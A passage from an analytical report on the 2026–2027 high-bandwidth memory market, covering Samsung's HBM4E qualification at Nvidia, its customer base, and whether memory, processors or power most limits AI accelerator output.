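It is harder to say whether Samsung has overtaken SK hynix. Bernstein estimated that it did in the third quarter. Samsung claimed only that its share of HBM appeared to have reached its share of DRAM, its goal for the second half of the year. TrendForce put Samsung's DRAM share at about 38%. If its HBM share was the same and Micron's stayed at 18%, SK hynix would be ahead with about 44%. Bernstein's revenue estimates imply the reverse, with about 44% for Samsung and 38% for SK hynix.

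Samsung's claim may have been a minimum, and companies and analysts do not always count HBM sales the same way. But on the day of the earnings call, *삼성도 HBM 1년치 완판… 고성능 메모리 ‘초격차’ 달린다* (반, 2026) still described Samsung as second in HBM.

Any lead could also be short-lived. SK hynix did not expect HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in its shipments and revenue until the fourth quarter, so its HBM4 sales were still growing when Bernstein made its estimate. The company told investors that its HBM4 yield was above plan and that it had raised its target, according to 권 and 박. In August, Samsung's chip chief warned executives not to treat the HBM4 comeback as proof of a complete recovery (Wang, 2026, *Samsung faces tougher HBM4E test after HBM4 comeback*).

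### The next approval

HBM4E, the seventh generation, will test whether Samsung has fixed the problems that held back HBM3E. In early October 2026 the Korean newspaper Hankyung reported that Samsung's 12-layer HBM4E had passed Nvidia's tests in late September. Samsung had not confirmed the result. The stack holds 48 GB, transfers 3.6 TB/s and combines 1c DRAM with Samsung's 4-nanometre base die, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA-minősítést kapott a Samsung HBM4E memóriája* (2026). Hankyung's report did not settle contracts or volumes, according to *Samsung HBM4E prošao NVIDIA kvalifikaciju za AI GPU* (2026).

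On its October 29 call, Samsung said only that customers had given "positive feedback" on its HBM4E samples, according to 권 (2026), *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 물량 완판...고객사 추가 공급 요청 지속"*. It did not announce approval, though it had every reason to do so if it could. The approval is plausible but unconfirmed. Samsung plans to start mass production in the first half of 2027 and increase output in the second.

Even a confirmed pass might not cover everything Nvidia wants to buy. Samsung has reportedly agreed to Nvidia's request for a custom version of HBM4E with a base die made on TSMC's 3-nanometre process (Shaik (2026), in *Samsung may use rival TSMC for Nvidia's custom HBM4E base dies*). A different base die would probably need its own tests. Samsung would also lose, for this product, the advantage of making the whole stack itself.

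Samsung appears to expect volume sales to Nvidia. Samsung and SK hynix both aim to begin large shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia in the second quarter of 2027, as Nvidia reconsiders the memory for its Rubin Ultra accelerators, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* (Wang, 2026).

### Google, AMD and Broadcom

While Samsung was shut out of Nvidia's best accelerators, it used much of its HBM capacity to supply other chip designers. It is now much less dependent on Nvidia than SK hynix is. The brokerage KB Securities expects Nvidia to take 35% of Samsung's HBM shipments in 2027, with Google, Amazon, AMD and others taking the rest. Macquarie, an investment bank, estimates that Nvidia takes about 65% of SK hynix's shipments. Both figures are from *Nvidia's weakening AI chip dominance to benefit Samsung* (Nam, 2026).

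Google and AMD are Samsung's largest HBM customers, according to Kim Dong-won, an analyst at KB Securities. Broadcom matters because it helps Google develop its TPUs. AMD plans to use Samsung's HBM4 in its MI455X accelerator. These customers let Samsung sell HBM, and gain experience making it, without Nvidia's approval.

They are also becoming a larger part of the market. TrendForce estimated that Nvidia's share of global HBM demand would fall from 66% in 2025 to 58% in 2026. Morgan Stanley forecast that it would be 37% in 2027, almost level with Google's 36%. If that forecast is even roughly right, failing one of Nvidia's tests would hurt a memory maker less than it hurt Samsung in 2024.

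The investment bank JPMorgan expected SK hynix to supply 54% of the HBM that Nvidia bought from the three makers in 2026, so a delay in qualifying its memory at Nvidia would hurt both companies badly. Samsung's wider customer base gives it some protection against such a delay, although part of that base depends on preliminary agreements. Its July memorandum with Broadcom could lead to more than $200 billion of business over five years, but that total includes contract chipmaking as well as memory.

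## Is memory now the scarcest input to AI growth?

Memory is probably the tightest limit on how many AI accelerators the industry can build in 2026 and 2027. The supply of advanced processors is the next tightest, though some analysts considered it the tighter limit in early 2026. Once built, accelerators also need electricity, a data centre and a buyer who can pay.

The scarcest input is the one that, if increased alone, would raise the number of working accelerators. In an example with invented numbers, the world has enough HBM in one year for 10 million accelerators, enough processors and packaging for 12 million, and enough powered sites for 9 million.

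| Change to the toy example | Working accelerators |
|---|---|
| No change | 9 million |
| HBM for 2 million more | 9 million |
| Processors and packaging for 2 million more | 9 million |
| Powered sites for 2 million more | 10 million |

Power is the scarcest input here. HBM is also short, because there are enough processors to build 2 million more accelerators than the HBM supply allows. Chip designers would compete for HBM and push up its price, but any extra HBM would go into accelerators that there is no power to run.

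Idle hardware is therefore a more useful sign of which input is scarcest than high prices and long queues, which cannot settle the question. Processors waiting for memory would suggest that memory is the limit, while finished accelerators in storage would suggest that power is.

### The case for memory

The bottleneck in building accelerators has already shifted once, from advanced packaging to HBM. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimated how much of the world's supply of each component went to the US chip designers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four companies used nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and by the second half of 2025 the four companies were taking nearly all the world's HBM.

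They used only about 11% of the most advanced processor wafers in 2024 and 2025. A designer could get more of those wafers by outbidding a phone maker, but there were hardly any other HBM buyers to outbid. Epoch AI expects the memory bottleneck to last through 2027. It also cites reports that large customers have offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines. Those customers would have less reason to do so if they expected a shortage of power or processors to limit them anyway.

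TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) projected that HBM shipments, measured in bits, would grow 50% to 60% in 2027 and still fall short of demand. SK hynix told investors in October 2026 that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply, as 권 and 박 reported.

Analysts also expect much higher HBM prices in 2027. In August 2026, according to TrendForce, some forecast a rise of more than 50% and the investment bank UBS forecast about 79%. In late September TrendForce itself forecast 121% (박, 2026, *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*). That is the rise in the average price of all HBM, so part of it comes from customers moving to HBM4, which costs more than HBM3E.

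### Fewer layers and slower memory

Chip designers are considering using less memory, which is the best evidence that memory limits production. Until mid-2026 Nvidia planned to use 12-layer HBM4E in Rubin Ultra, the successor to Rubin. It then began to evaluate 8-layer HBM4E and 12-layer or 8-layer HBM4, according to TrendForce. Several cloud companies were considering similar cuts for their own chips.

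Two 12-layer stacks use as many DRAM chips as three 8-layer stacks. If each accelerator keeps the same number of stacks, switching from 12 layers to 8 lets the same DRAM supply serve 50% more accelerators. In the toy example, there would be enough HBM for 15 million accelerators instead of 10 million. Power would still limit the total to 9 million, and even with unlimited power there would be enough processors for only 12 million. A designer short of processors or power would normally want more memory on each accelerator, to get the most out of it.

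SK hynix called the move to lower stacks a prime example of demand overwhelming supply, and has allowed for it in its supply plans. But SK hynix is a seller, and cost is one of two other possible motives. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gave a 2027 price range for HBM4 of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit. At those prices, the 288 GB in one Rubin accelerator would cost roughly $6,900 to $12,700.

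Nvidia has reportedly tested versions of Rubin Ultra with as little as 192 GB of memory (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*). That is a third less than Rubin has, but it would cut the memory cost by only 20% to 27%. Each stack needs a base die however few layers it has, which makes shorter stacks more expensive per gigabyte. 박 reports that 8-layer HBM will cost about 10% to 20% more per gigabyte than 12-layer.

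The other motive is technical risk. TrendForce says Nvidia's main aim for Rubin Ultra is faster data transfer, ahead of the number of GPUs it can ship. Memory makers may not qualify 12-layer HBM4E in time or reach good yields with it, so Nvidia would have reason to prepare alternatives even if DRAM were plentiful. Still, TrendForce names the DRAM shortage as one of the two main causes. Nvidia also decided to halve the low-power DRAM on its Vera Rubin modules because it expected that memory to stay scarce through 2027.

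In early November 2026, the hardware site ServeTheHome reported that Nvidia had cut Rubin's memory bandwidth by about 13%, from the 22 TB/s first announced to 19.2 TB/s, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026). Computing performance did not change. In the earlier example of a model with 100 GB of weights, the maximum speed for one user falls from 220 tokens a second to 192.

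The cut affects some systems more than others. In Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, memory capacity stayed the same. In its eight-GPU server, capacity fell from 2.3 TB to 2 TB and bandwidth fell by 26%, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*.

Difficulty making fast HBM4 is a plausible reason the required speed fell from about 10.75 gigabits per second on each data line to 9.375. In March 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis had already described speeds of around 11 gigabits per second as hard to reach with acceptable yields. But Nvidia also cut the speed of NVLink, the connection between its GPUs, by 17%, which is unrelated to HBM. The lower HBM4 speed is therefore weak evidence of a memory shortage.

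### Processors and packaging

SemiAnalysis made the strongest case that processors were scarcer than memory. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) described TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers as one of the biggest constraints on AI, if not the biggest, and memory as the next biggest. All the main accelerator families were moving to the 3-nanometre process in 2026. The report estimated that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output that year and 86% in 2027. TSMC would be unable to meet demand fully for two years because it had too little clean-room space.

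This fits Epoch AI's account better than it first appears. Epoch AI's figures end in 2025, when most accelerators still used older processes, and it also expected advanced processors to become a more serious bottleneck. It is harder to tell which shortage has been worse since March 2026. Nvidia began looking at smaller memory configurations in the third quarter, which suggests that memory had become the tighter constraint, at least in its plans for 2027.

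The memory shortage may also be freeing up wafers for AI processors. Expensive memory raises the price of phones, so people buy fewer and phone makers need fewer 3-nanometre wafers. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a quarter of the smartphone wafers planned for 2026 would be enough to make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. By September, Micron thought shipments of both phones and PCs could fall by a double-digit percentage in 2026, according to 鲍.

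Lower phone and PC sales also free up DRAM, but this helps less. By the same SemiAnalysis estimates, a 25% cut in consumer shipments would free DRAM bits equal to nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand. HBM needs about three times the wafer area per bit, so those wafers would yield additional HBM equal to only about a quarter of that demand. In the firm's main scenario, consumer shipments fall by 10% to 15%, and it believed memory makers had already planned for that.

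Advanced packaging is less likely to be the scarcest input than it was in 2024. The gap between demand for TSMC's packaging and the company's capacity should narrow from about 20% in early 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year, according to TrendForce figures in TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*. TSMC also has little reason to build more packaging capacity than its processor wafers can fill. Chip designers can also use other packaging companies, such as ASE and Amkor, or Intel's rival method.

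### Power and data centres

The supply of power limits where accelerators can run, even if factories can build enough of them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast in late 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked finished data centres close to power. This meets the test for a power limit, but only for one company at one time.

A few months later Chiam and colleagues wrote that power had been one of the constraints in earlier years and that the industry had now entered a silicon shortage. They thought companies would have spent even more on data centres if they could have got the chips. SemiAnalysis also reported that it had asked every specialist cloud provider it knew for a small cluster of GPUs and found that other customers had already reserved everything. This shows that working accelerators were scarce, but a shortage of power could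 also have made them scarce.

Both accounts can be right, because companies cannot easily trade powered sites. One company may lack chips while another lacks a building to put them in. In that case, no single input is the scarcest worldwide, and extra HBM helps only the companies that have somewhere to use it.

### Record profits and a falling share price

In late October 2026 SK hynix reported the highest quarterly profit in its history, yet its shares were just over 50% below their mid-year peak because investors feared that AI spending would slow. Ganglani attributes this fear to continued bottlenecks in data-centre construction and doubts about whether the spending would pay off. If either concern proves right, customers will want less memory than the makers expect.

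The fall is evidence that investors took these risks seriously, but it is a poor guide to when demand might weaken. Other AI shares fell too, and SK hynix rose 10.9% on the day of its results.

The Bank of Korea estimated that South Korea's exports could fall as much as $100 billion short of earlier forecasts if large US technology companies cut their infrastructure spending. That is roughly a tenth of the country's total exports for 2026, which were on course to pass $1 trillion. The bank presented this as a risk rather than its main forecast.

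Memory could itself bring that slowdown closer by using up buyers' money. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that capital spending by the major cloud companies would rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. It expected DRAM and NAND to take 47% of the total in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If spending in 2025 was 100, these forecasts imply:

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total capital spending | 198 | 297 |
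| DRAM and NAND | 93 | 202 |
| Everything else | 105 | 95 |

Spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall by about 10%. That is hard to reconcile with plans to install many more accelerators, so the 68% may be too high. If it is roughly right, cloud companies will be paying mainly for more expensive memory, and both money and the number of chips will limit growth.

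### Market power, duplicate orders and substitutes

High prices could also come from the three makers' market power. Claire Burch of Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, argues that the shortage may be partly deliberate and that AI companies seem to be buying more memory than they need (Burch 2026, *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?*). The makers do have some control over supply, but Burch's argument is about why memory is scarce. Even if the makers are holding back supply, an extra stack would still let a designer build another accelerator, as long as the designer has the processor and the power.

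Market power makes prices a poor measure of how scarce HBM is, and the timing of contracts distorts them further. The makers usually set HBM prices once a year, while conventional DRAM prices change every quarter, as TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) explained. HBM prices are therefore expected to jump in 2027 partly because they are catching up with increases that buyers of conventional DRAM have already paid.

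Orders can also overstate demand. A customer that needs 100 stacks and fears a shortage might ask each of the three makers for 60. The makers would then count demand for 180 stacks, but requests for 80 of them would disappear once the customer had enough. The requests SK hynix reports, which total more than twice its supply, could include many like these. But SK hynix would have memory left over only if more than half of the requested volume disappeared.

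Few companies would pay a deposit on memory they did not expect to use, so deposits and take-or-pay contracts are much better evidence of demand than the claim that customers have requested more than SK hynix can supply. However, they support only the volumes that customers have signed for, not the additional requests.

Buyers can also get by with less memory. Micron said in September that server makers were shipping more servers partly because the memory in each one was growing more slowly than expected. Operators can move some of the KV cache from HBM to cheaper flash storage. They can also store a model's weights with fewer bits per number. Halving the 100 GB of weights in the earlier example would double the maximum speed for one user by halving the reading time.

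These savings reduce the memory needed for a given amount of work, but total demand may still grow. If each answer costs less to produce, people and companies may ask for many more. Micron expects larger models, longer conversations and more simultaneous users to keep raising demand, although it sells memory and would benefit if they did. Using fewer layers also leaves an accelerator with less memory for a large model and its caches.

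Judging by prices, buyers do not yet seem to have found enough ways to save memory to end the shortage. According to EconoTimes, TrendForce expects conventional DRAM prices to keep rising in the first half of 2027, then stay flat or rise by up to 5% in each of the last two quarters. Its quarterly forecasts imply an increase of 8% to 31% over the year.

### Earlier forecasts

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated how large a training run the world could support by the end of the decade. Power was the tightest limit it studied, allowing a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations. Chip production would allow about 9 × 10²⁹, with packaging and HBM as the main obstacles to making more chips. Both became bottlenecks within about a year, one after the other. The study's ranking of power as a tighter limit than chips was for 2030, so it remains untested.

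Morgan Stanley was much less accurate. In September 2024 it cut its target price for SK hynix shares by more than half and warned of an oversupply of HBM in 2025. Instead, HBM became the bottleneck that year, even though US export controls largely closed the Chinese market. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung had sold 7 million stacks there in December 2024 alone.

HBM3E prices for 2026 rose after designers raised their orders for accelerators, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025). Nvidia had opened talks on 2026 supplies in May 2025, when buyers had the upper hand, and early prices were well below those of 2025. Those early prices were consistent with Goldman Sachs's July 2025 prediction that HBM prices would fall in 2026 as competition grew and bargaining power moved to Nvidia.

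Both banks expected supply to catch up with demand but underestimated how many accelerators customers would order. Forecasts of a shortage through 2027 could be wrong for the opposite reason, if customers order fewer accelerators than expected. The HBM market changed direction within months in 2025, so a forecast for 2028 or 2029 deserves much less confidence than one for early 2027.

### How much memory slows growth

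AI computing has kept growing quickly during the shortage. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is about 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Memory cannot explain the whole slowdown, because it became the main bottleneck only in 2025.

Growth at this pace is possible even if HBM supply grows much more slowly. The middle of TrendForce's forecast for 2027 is a 55% increase in HBM bits. If the memory in each accelerator stays the same, the industry could build 55% more accelerators. Sriramaneni estimates that the computing performance of each accelerator triples every two years, which is about 1.73-fold growth a year. Together, these increases would raise total computing performance about 2.7-fold in a year (1.55 × 1.73), slightly faster than Epoch AI's estimate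 for recent years.

The outlook is worse for generating answers, which depends on bandwidth. Sriramaneni estimates that HBM bandwidth grows at most about 1.41-fold a year. With 55% more accelerators, total bandwidth would grow at most about 2.2-fold, doubling every ten and a half months at best. Using 8-layer stacks could raise the number of accelerators further, but only if there were also enough processors, packaging and power for them.
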